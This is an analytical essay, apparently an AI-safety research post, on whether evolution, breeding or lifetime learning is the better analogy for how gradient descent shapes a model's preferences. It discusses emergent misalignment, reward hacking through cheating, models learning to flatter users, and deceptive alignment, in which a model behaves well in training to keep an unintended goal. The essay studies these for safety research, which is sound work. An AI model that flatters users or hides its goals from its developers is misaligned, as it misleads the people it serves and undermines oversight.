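|---|---|---|
| Selection, old limit | 1 bit per generation | up to 1,000 bits |
| Selection, newer limit | 10,000 animals, cost of selection 0.03 | up to 600,000 bits |
| Pretraining | a million tokens per batch, 1 bit learned per token | 1 billion bits |
| Outcome reinforcement learning | 256 episodes per batch, each scored as success or failure | up to 256,000 bits |

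For pretraining, the claim holds under both limits. A billion bits is a million times the old limit and about 1,700 times the newer one. One bit learned per token may be too generous, because a model with 8 billion weights can keep only about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trains on. Even at that rate, the network would keep 2 million bits from a thousand batches, more than three times Hledík and colleagues' limit for selection under favourable conditions.

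Yudkowsky and Soares mention only batches of tokens, so their claim as worded doesn't cover outcome rewards. If we extend it to rewards, it is secure only under the old limit. At a success rate of 1%, the 256,000 episodes supply about 20,000 bits, and they would supply fewer than 1,000 only if the model succeeded less than about 3 times in 10,000. But even the maximum of 256,000 bits is less than half the newer limit.

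These figures measure how much information the rewards supply, and a network may keep much less. The adapter with 13 trained numbers improved a model's performance at mathematics after 90,000 attempts, although it could hold only 208 bits. Natural selection could add that much information in about 200 generations, even under the old limit.

The difference in capacity is easier to establish. If Llama 3.1 405B stores 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, as smaller networks do, it can hold roughly 100 to 180 gigabytes, compared with 0.75 gigabytes for the human genome.

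It is less clear that this difference explains friendship. Suppose instructions for betraying friends only when it is safe would take 10,000 bits. They would fill less than two millionths of the genome. Selection would need at least 10,000 generations to add them under the old limit, but as few as 17 under the newer one. Genome size therefore cannot be the whole reason selection produced friendship, and the speed of selection may not be either.

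Alex Turner's argument about what the genome can refer to may explain this better. To specify when betrayal is safe, genes would have to encode the concept of a situation in which nobody will find out. Each person learns that concept from experience, and it has no fixed place in the brain for genes to refer to. If this was the obstacle, a larger genome or faster selection would not have removed it. Gradient descent has no similar difficulty, because a pretrained network can already represent such situations. Yudkowsky and Soares could then keep their conclusion about special cases without relying on the number of bits per generation.

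### When complexity pays

Bandwidth is an upper limit, so a process that can add a billion bits need not use them on complicated preferences. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when a network will learn a more complex rule. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. For *N* examples,

total length = *L* + *N* × *D*,

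where *L* is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a network could learn either to be friendly to everyone, which takes 50 bits to describe, or to be friendly with a long list of exceptions, which takes 1,050. Suppose the exceptions also match the training data slightly better, which saves 0.01 bits per example. The exceptions add 1,000 bits, so the savings equal the added length after 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 examples. Until then, the simple rule gives the shorter total description of the rule and the data, even if the network has room for billions of bits.

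Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits from several artificial sources. The network had to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. It could use the digit's shape, which was reliable, or its colour, which was easier to learn but indicated different answers in different sources. Every picture also had a watermark that could reveal its source, and therefore which answer the colour indicated, but the network had to memorise many random patterns to use it.

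The theory predicts that a network will start with colour, a crude shortcut, and switch to shape, a sound rule, as it gets more data. If watermarks predict the answer better than shape alone, even more data should lead it to a complicated rule that uses them, and it should then fail on pictures from a new source. The networks followed the predicted sequence.

This was a small classification task, and nothing in it resembled a preference. If the theory also applies to preferences, pretraining supplies enough data for a network to learn a great many exceptions, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But each exception has to improve the network's predictions enough to outweigh the complexity it adds, and bandwidth alone cannot ensure that it does.

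### Where the bias towards simplicity comes from

Some of a network's simplicity bias exists before training. If we set a network's weights at random, simple functions would turn up far more often than complicated ones, because many more weight settings produce them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko review evidence that a function's frequency falls roughly exponentially with its description length. If the frequency halved with each additional bit, a function that took 20 more bits to describe would be about a million times rarer.

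*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks chosen at random from those that fit the training images perfectly. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, almost all of which could only be +1 or −1, and the training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 small images. There were too many combinations of weights to try them all, so the paper used a method from physics to estimate how well a randomly chosen network would typically do on new images. Networks trained by gradient descent did better, but their advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

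At least in these small networks, much of the tendency to find solutions that work on new data seems to come from the network's design. This makes the fact that every weight can change weaker evidence that almost any pattern is equally easy to learn. A network with a billion adjustable weights may still reach simple functions first because most weight settings produce them. However, the experiment measured accuracy on new images, not simplicity.

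Developers often push networks further towards simple functions by penalising large weights during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that keeping the weights small is enough to favour functions that a short program could compute.

However, a solution that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses work that traces simplicity bias to the function most networks apply to each neuron's output. That function suits image recognition but not learning from tables of data. According to the same survey, nobody has proved a link between the simplicity of an individual network and its success on new data. A network's simplicity bias therefore does not guarantee that it will find the solution a developer would call simple, such as caring about the user.

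Emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence about dispositions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a 14-billion-weight model by training rank-1 adapters in only nine layers. The network had ample room to store bad advice on one subject as a special case, yet it changed much more broadly. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the network's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, as one would expect if a single change caused both shifts.

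Other researchers doubt that the change is so tidy. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length explained most of an effect in which a small number of good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could make the models misaligned and then well behaved again several times over. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the amount of misalignment also depends on which judge scores the answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for the broad change as still contested. Networks can learn a general disposition where a narrow one would have been enough, but it is too early to say that they usually do.

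### Complex preferences from little information

A narrow channel does not keep preferences simple either. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* argues that human values are complex but that a description of them fits in the genome. This is true only if the description can leave out everything that people learn. The genome gives a child the capacity to enjoy music and care what others think, but no gene specifies a favourite song or a view on inheritance tax. Someone who knew a person's genome but nothing about their life could not work these out.

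Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress the role of culture. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, with a large part in ending most slavery. That belief spread partly because it obliged Christians to convert others. Predicting how modern people feel about slavery would have required knowing which ideas would spread, as well as which genes people carried. The simple devices in the genome therefore became part of complex adult preferences.

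Something similar may happen when a training stage supplies few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling because it supplies so few. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a few bits of feedback could select a complicated character, which would help explain both why reinforcement learning works and how it could produce complex preferences.

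Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then also said that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. The bird examples contained no information about the number of states, but they made the model more likely to speak like someone from the nineteenth century, and it had already learned in pretraining what such a person would say. The model's use of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when it explains why humans crave sugar may have a similar origin, since its developers had no obvious reason to reward it for talking as though it had a body.

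This proposal reverses the shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for sympathy. In their account, early humans predicted other people using the machinery behind their own behaviour. A language model may instead produce its own behaviour using the machinery it developed for predicting people. If so, playing a friendly character could be the simplest way for a network to look friendly, because it would not have to store a separate friendly reply for each situation.

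The comparison with predicting drunk people is still a fair objection, because a network could play a friendly character for some other reason. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims beyond the character's, and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. But they cite experiments in which researchers found patterns of network activity that accompany secrecy or sarcasm in human writing. When the researchers added these patterns to the network's activity, the assistant became secretive or sarcastic. The network evidently uses some of the same patterns to describe a trait and to display it.

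### What the extra information is about

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa agrees that gradient descent allows much finer control than evolution, and sees this as an advantage for developers. Weights affect behaviour more directly than genes do. Training can change a weight by any amount, whereas selection can only act on existing alleles. An episode is far shorter than a generation, and one network can combine what it learns from many episodes, while sexual reproduction mixes genes inefficiently.

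Kwa thinks the main benefit is that developers can respond to problems as they appear. If an AI system did something terrible, such as killing people, developers could train it on many situations in which it must not do so. An animal breeder would have to wait dozens of generations for suitable mutations to appear and spread, and those mutations might do harm elsewhere in the brain. Kwa does not claim that finer control is enough to make AI safe. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, also compares training to breeding.

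One objection is that repeating a crude process more often does not make it more precise. Developers who correct one proxy may introduce another, and they can respond only to problems they notice. Both sides accept that training can supply a great deal of information. They disagree about whether the additional information distinguishes what the developer intended from the proxies that resemble it.

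The maze with red doors shows why the amount of information cannot settle this question. As long as every door is red, the door rule and the redness rule have the same *D* in the formula used by Marty and colleagues, so the rule with the shorter description is the better choice however many mazes there are. Suppose that one maze in 1,000 has a blue door, and that the redness rule needs 5 extra bits for each of these. That averages 0.005 bits per maze. If the door rule takes 30 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after 6,000 mazes, entirely because of the six with blue doors. A developer who suspects the problem can add more blue doors, which is the kind of control Kwa has in mind.

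Human ratings can have the opposite effect. Suppose raters usually prefer honest answers, but some reward flattery on certain subjects. "Be honest" is then a short rule that fits most of the ratings, but a model that also learns whom to flatter, and about what, fits them better. If this knowledge takes 2,000 bits to describe and saves 0.02 bits per comparison, the total saving exceeds 2,000 bits after 100,000 comparisons. More data would then produce a more complex preference that is further from what the developer wanted, much as the watermarks drew the networks away from the shapes of the digits.

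An experiment could test which of these cases is closer to the training of real language models. Researchers could train copies of a model on increasing amounts of feedback, keeping the proportion of raters' mistakes the same, and see whether the copies trained on more feedback are more honest or more selective in their flattery.

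## Is natural selection the right comparison for gradient descent?

Comparing how much information natural selection and gradient descent supply is useful only if the two processes do the same kind of job. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that they do not. Selection shapes an animal's way of learning and the rewards it learns from, whereas gradient descent directly shapes the network that performs the task. He therefore considers learning within a lifetime a better guide to training than evolution is.

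### A billion steps of learning per generation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, was responding to a prediction by Nate Soares. Soares expected AI systems to become suddenly more capable in many fields at once, and the methods that had kept them well behaved to fail at the same time. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Pope's essay, which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, describes evolution as a process with two levels:

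1. Animals are born with brains that can learn.
2. Over their lives, they go through billions of steps of learning.
3. They die, and what they learned dies with them.
4. Differences in their number of offspring slightly change the species' genes.

If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Unlike other animals, humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

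This estimate crudely treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second provides another check. At that rate, a person takes in at most 6.3 billion bits in 20 years, and one ten-thousandth of this is 630,000 bits. That is 630,000 times the old limit of one bit per generation for selection, but only about 1,000 times the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' limit allows under favourable conditions. Pope's figure lies between these two ratios, and culture is much faster than selection under either limit.

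The two levels also affect what we can learn from human preferences. No one alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A modern child learns from different food, people and technology, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as the results of separate training runs. If a developer trained two fresh networks on different data, it would not be surprising if they behaved differently, and the difference would not show how the first network, once trained, would behave on the second network's data. Pope's view therefore counts against the common claim that evolution trained humans in one environment and that their preferences then went wrong in another, where they have sweeteners and contraception.

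Genes influence a person's preferences by shaping how the brain learns and what it innately finds rewarding. Pope argues that if we knew both, along with everything the person had experienced, we would learn nothing more about the person's preferences by also knowing what selection had favoured.

To reproduce the human case, a developer would have to put one learning process inside another and give the inner one a reward that leaves out the developer's aims. The inner process would also have to run unsupervised and do about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this. He mentions an experimental method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no computing in the inner loop.

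Pope's alternative is part of shard theory, which the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) describes as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In a footnote, Pope claims only that lifetime learning is more informative than evolution, a bar he considers very low.

### What corresponds to a gene?

The dispute is partly about which parts of evolution and training correspond. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* describes the usual version of the analogy, in which a network's weights correspond to genes. In Pope's version, they correspond to the connections in a brain:

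| In evolution | If weights are like genes | If weights are like brain connections |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | gradient descent | developers choosing how to train |
| Genes | the weights | the training code and rewards |
| A lifetime | one pass through the network | one training run |

If weights are like genes, a network would resemble a human only if it contained a learning process of its own. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent would produce one. A gene acts many times during an animal's life, and a nerve cell can fire repeatedly, so a single mutation could set up a repeating process such as reward learning. A transformer uses each weight only once per pass, so to repeat a procedure within a pass it would need a separate copy for each repetition.

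The essay's author abandoned this argument after finding a paper in which simplified transformers learned a variant of gradient descent, but later decided that the result applied only to very particular problems. The argument is weaker for models that reason in writing. They rerun the same weights for every token and can build on what they have already written, so a long answer could include many rounds of trial and error. This would still differ from how a brain learns, because the weights stay the same.

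If weights are like brain connections, developers play the role of natural selection, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers choose a reward without knowing exactly what it will produce. Each new network usually starts with random weights, much as a baby starts without its parents' memories. Pope objects that developers and natural selection arrive at a method of learning for very different reasons, so the results of one are a poor guide to the results of the other. Developers can also stop a training run halfway and change the reward, whereas natural selection cannot intervene when an animal learns to want something that will leave it with fewer offspring.

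### Whether human preferences are still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks Pope sets too strict a standard by dismissing a precedent whenever we understand its cause and that cause does not apply to AI. He asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that humans consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argues that this would surely change what we expected from AI, so observing the opposite should also count as evidence.

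Pope answered with probabilities. We can apply his reasoning to preferences by asking how likely it is that trained systems have a general tendency to favour proxies. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(observation | tendency) / P(observation | no tendency),

where the observation is that humans do not pursue reproductive success for its own sake. Suppose that we start with a 20% probability that the tendency exists, and that it would make the observation certain. If the observation had only a 5% probability without the tendency, it raises our estimate from 20% to about 83%. If it had a 50% probability, our estimate rises to 33%. If the two levels of evolution made the observation certain anyway, our estimate stays at 20%.

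Pope made this argument about the sudden growth in human abilities, and he puts the last probability close to 1. He thinks the world Mowshowitz imagines is almost impossible. For preferences, Alex Turner's argument that the genome cannot refer directly to learned concepts also supports a high probability. If the probability is high, human preferences are weak evidence of a general tendency, but they are still some evidence unless it is exactly 1.

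Mowshowitz is also little reassured by the idea of separate training runs. He argues that if preferences depend so heavily on each run's data and conditions, developers who train more capable systems on new data should expect new preferences too. Pope replied that a system's preferences could hardly come from anywhere else, and that developers choose the data and conditions. This lets developers influence the resulting preferences, but they also need to be able to predict them.

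Mowshowitz questions why the inner process would have to be billions of times stronger. He points out that natural selection still constrains culture to some extent. Communities that discouraged having children, such as monastic orders, remained small. This check worked better when culture changed slowly, but now has little effect on cultures that can spread within a generation. His example suggests that an outer process loses control once the inner process changes faster than the outer one can correct it, and that this can happen when the inner process is far less than a billion times faster.

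### What animals pass on besides genes

Critics have also questioned Pope's account of the biology. Animals pass on hormones, microbes and altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam, and some teach their young. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which may help young monkeys imitate their parents. If animals could already pass on so much, the loss of learning at death may not be what limited their abilities. Human abilities may have started to grow quickly for some other reason, such as symbolic language or the use of fire.

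Pope replied that these channels are more or less full. A young beaver may inherit a dam, but beavers do not improve their dam designs from one generation to the next, so each generation gets about the same advantage. Human culture, by contrast, keeps growing. His critics doubt that capacity is the limit, because a young monkey that can watch its parents all day could in principle learn much more from them than it does. They conclude that we don't understand the origin of culture well enough to rule out something similar happening with AI.

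This objection weakens Pope's claims about abilities more than his claims about preferences. If a young animal copies what its mother eats, it may acquire a taste that none of its genes specify, so a preference the mother learned can persist after she dies. But the young animal still acquires the taste through learning, as Pope's account of preferences requires.

Language models have something like a culture too, since developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Pope considers this riskier than changing a network's design, because he thinks models get their values mostly from their training data. Over many rounds, the data could drift away from what people value. He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances.

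### Breeding with an aim

Breeding resembles training more closely than wild selection does, because a breeder has an aim. A dog breeder chooses a trait, controls the dogs' living conditions, examines each litter and can change the criteria for the next one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably show these traits throughout the current range of human behaviour. He thinks the method might keep working, with careful breeders, until the humans were far more capable than anyone today.

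The comparison also depends on how we describe what selection favours. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the optimist Simplicia notes that we normally say a farmer breeds cows for milk, although we could also say he breeds them for fitness, since the fittest cows are by definition the ones that breed. By the same standard, nature selected humans to find food, mates and allies and to avoid disease, and most people do want these things. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* similarly concludes that if the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what their training selected for.

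Such descriptions are easier to give in hindsight. Before calorie-free sweeteners existed, "selected to eat sweet food" and "selected to eat energy-rich food" described almost the same behaviour. A developer who rewards helpful answers has the same difficulty, because "selected to help" and "selected to please" may both describe the rewarded behaviour.

Simplicia's opponent, Doomimir, gives two examples of breeding that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of having fewer offspring. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Suppose four hens each lay six eggs a week, and one starts bullying the others, who then lay only four each. The bully ranks first, but the coop's total falls from 24 eggs to 18. A breeder who compared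 whole coops would not select her. Simplicia accepts both examples but blames the breeders for not thinking carefully about what they were selecting for.

She also argues that training allows more precise control. Developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs, and she cannot imagine anyone breeding an animal that speaks perfect English. Developers can also choose the rewards, while parents and animal trainers can choose only some of them. People sometimes enjoy cruelty or cheating because of innate rewards that teachers cannot remove.

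However, developers can reward a behaviour only if they can recognise it. Breeders can see how an animal looks and acts but not what it wants, and selection controls only the traits that affect which animals reproduce. Tigers' orange fur is conspicuous to humans, but this made no difference to selection because their prey have trouble telling orange from green. Bulldogs have the faces that breeders wanted, but also unwanted breathing problems. A network could similarly have dispositions that none of its developers' tests detect. People also know roughly what to expect of dogs after living with them for thousands of years, but they have little experience with language models.

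Two considerations weaken this objection. Networks' simplicity bias may make most of the strange possibilities very unlikely. Developers can also look inside a network, which a dog breeder cannot do with a dog. For example, Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a network's activity that predicted its choices and could be used to control them. But a simple function may still be the wrong one, and a direction that predicts which task a model will choose does not explain why the model favours it.

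### Squirrels and the order of learning

Even precise control may come too late if a system acquires its first preferences before it can understand their purpose. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with squirrels. To hide nuts for the sake of having offspring, a squirrel would need to understand how winter, food and mating are related. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they could have evolved a brain capable of that. A slight urge to hide nuts helped immediately, so selection favoured it.

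Such instincts can be crude. A few studies have found that squirrels leave more than 70% of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human taste for sugar in the same way, arguing that our ancestors' brains had no concept of nutrition that genes could have connected to rewards.

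Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever improves behaviour most easily and immediately. They suggest that recent models flatter users because of a basic drive of this kind. A much more capable system might pass through a stage with many such drives and keep some of them. They present this as only one example of how training could go wrong.

Language models, however, learn in a different order from squirrels. By the time developers reward a model for being helpful, it has already learned from pretraining text what people mean by help, kindness and deceit. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia argues that a little reinforcement learning is less dangerous if a model got most of its abilities from imitating human text. Training could strengthen the influence of the concept of kindness that the network already has, so it would not have to build a crude substitute.

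In 2023, David Wheaton used this order to argue that deceptive alignment is unlikely. In deceptive alignment, a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well during training so that they will not change that goal. To do this, the model needs a long-term goal and must understand that it is being trained. Wheaton argued that a pretrained model would probably understand what its developers want before it had both. Training could then direct it towards the intended goal before it had another goal to protect.

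But a model can understand kindness without favouring it, and a pretrained model can write convincingly as a cruel character who understands kindness well. Pretraining also teaches a model about approval, which usually accompanies helpfulness during training. The order of learning therefore explains how a preference could attach to a complicated concept, but not why it would attach to the intended one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system without any shallow instincts would face this ambiguity, because user ratings do not distinguish helping people from getting them to say they were helped.

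The order is also not entirely clear. Pretraining could leave a model with shallow tendencies, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking. Later, reinforcement learning may teach skills that people rarely describe in writing, so the model may have to form new concepts while already receiving rewards for using them. The squirrel argument would then apply to those concepts, but not to older ones such as honesty.

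In the experiments, training models to write insecure code or to cheat had much less effect on their other behaviour when the context made those actions acceptable. This suggests that training acts through concepts, because context should have made little difference if training had produced only an urge to write a certain kind of code. But both experiments trained models to do something undesirable, so they do not show that training on good behaviour would produce the preference its developers intended.

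### An experiment with praise

Researchers could test the role of timing by saving copies of the same network early, midway and late in pretraining, then rewarding each copy for useful advice in answers that always also contain praise. They could then let each copy choose between harsh advice that solves a user's problem and warm praise that does not.

The early copies would probably choose praise, because they would not yet understand much about people's problems. If the late copies mostly chose useful advice, this would support the idea that a preference can attach to the intended concept once the network has learned it. If they chose praise as often as the early copies, understanding the concept would have made no difference. The researchers would have to compare copies that performed equally well on the rewarded task, since a late copy would probably learn it faster.

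The squirrel argument also assumes that early drives last. To test this, researchers could train an early copy of a model to favour praise, resume its pretraining and then reward useful advice whether or not it contained praise. Marty and colleagues' networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape when they had enough data, which suggests that a network can replace an early shortcut. But those networks always learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always praises the user will rarely produce frank criticism, so training will rarely have a chance to reward it. An early preference could therefore last longer under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, even if both favoured useful advice equally.

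### Where each comparison holds

Each comparison captures some features of training and misses others:

| Feature of training | Closest comparison |
|---|---|
| Each update changes a working system and builds on earlier ones | lifetime learning |
| Both prediction errors and rewards drive learning | lifetime learning |
| Developers choose the target and can change it | breeding |
| Developers try several training methods and keep the best | breeding |
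| Different internal causes of the same behaviour can earn the same reward | all of them |
| The procedure calculates how each weight affects the error | none |
| Developers can copy a network exactly and repeat its training | none |

Lifetime learning is the best comparison for how quickly a preference can form, because an animal and a network can both change what they favour without a new generation. It is less useful for predicting which preferences will form. The genome largely fixes an animal's innate rewards, whereas developers can quickly replace one reward with another. Brains also learn from far less data than language models do, and probably do not calculate gradients in the same way. These differences may partly explain why a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's behaviour so broadly, while people's values rarely seem to shift so abruptly.

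Natural selection is still a clear example of how a process can reward one thing and produce a preference for another. The maze with red doors shows that this can happen without two levels of learning, as long as the proxy and the target occur together during training. But we cannot infer from evolution how often it will happen in language models, because a pretrained network has human concepts for training to work with and a genome does not. Finding the frequency requires experiments on networks themselves.
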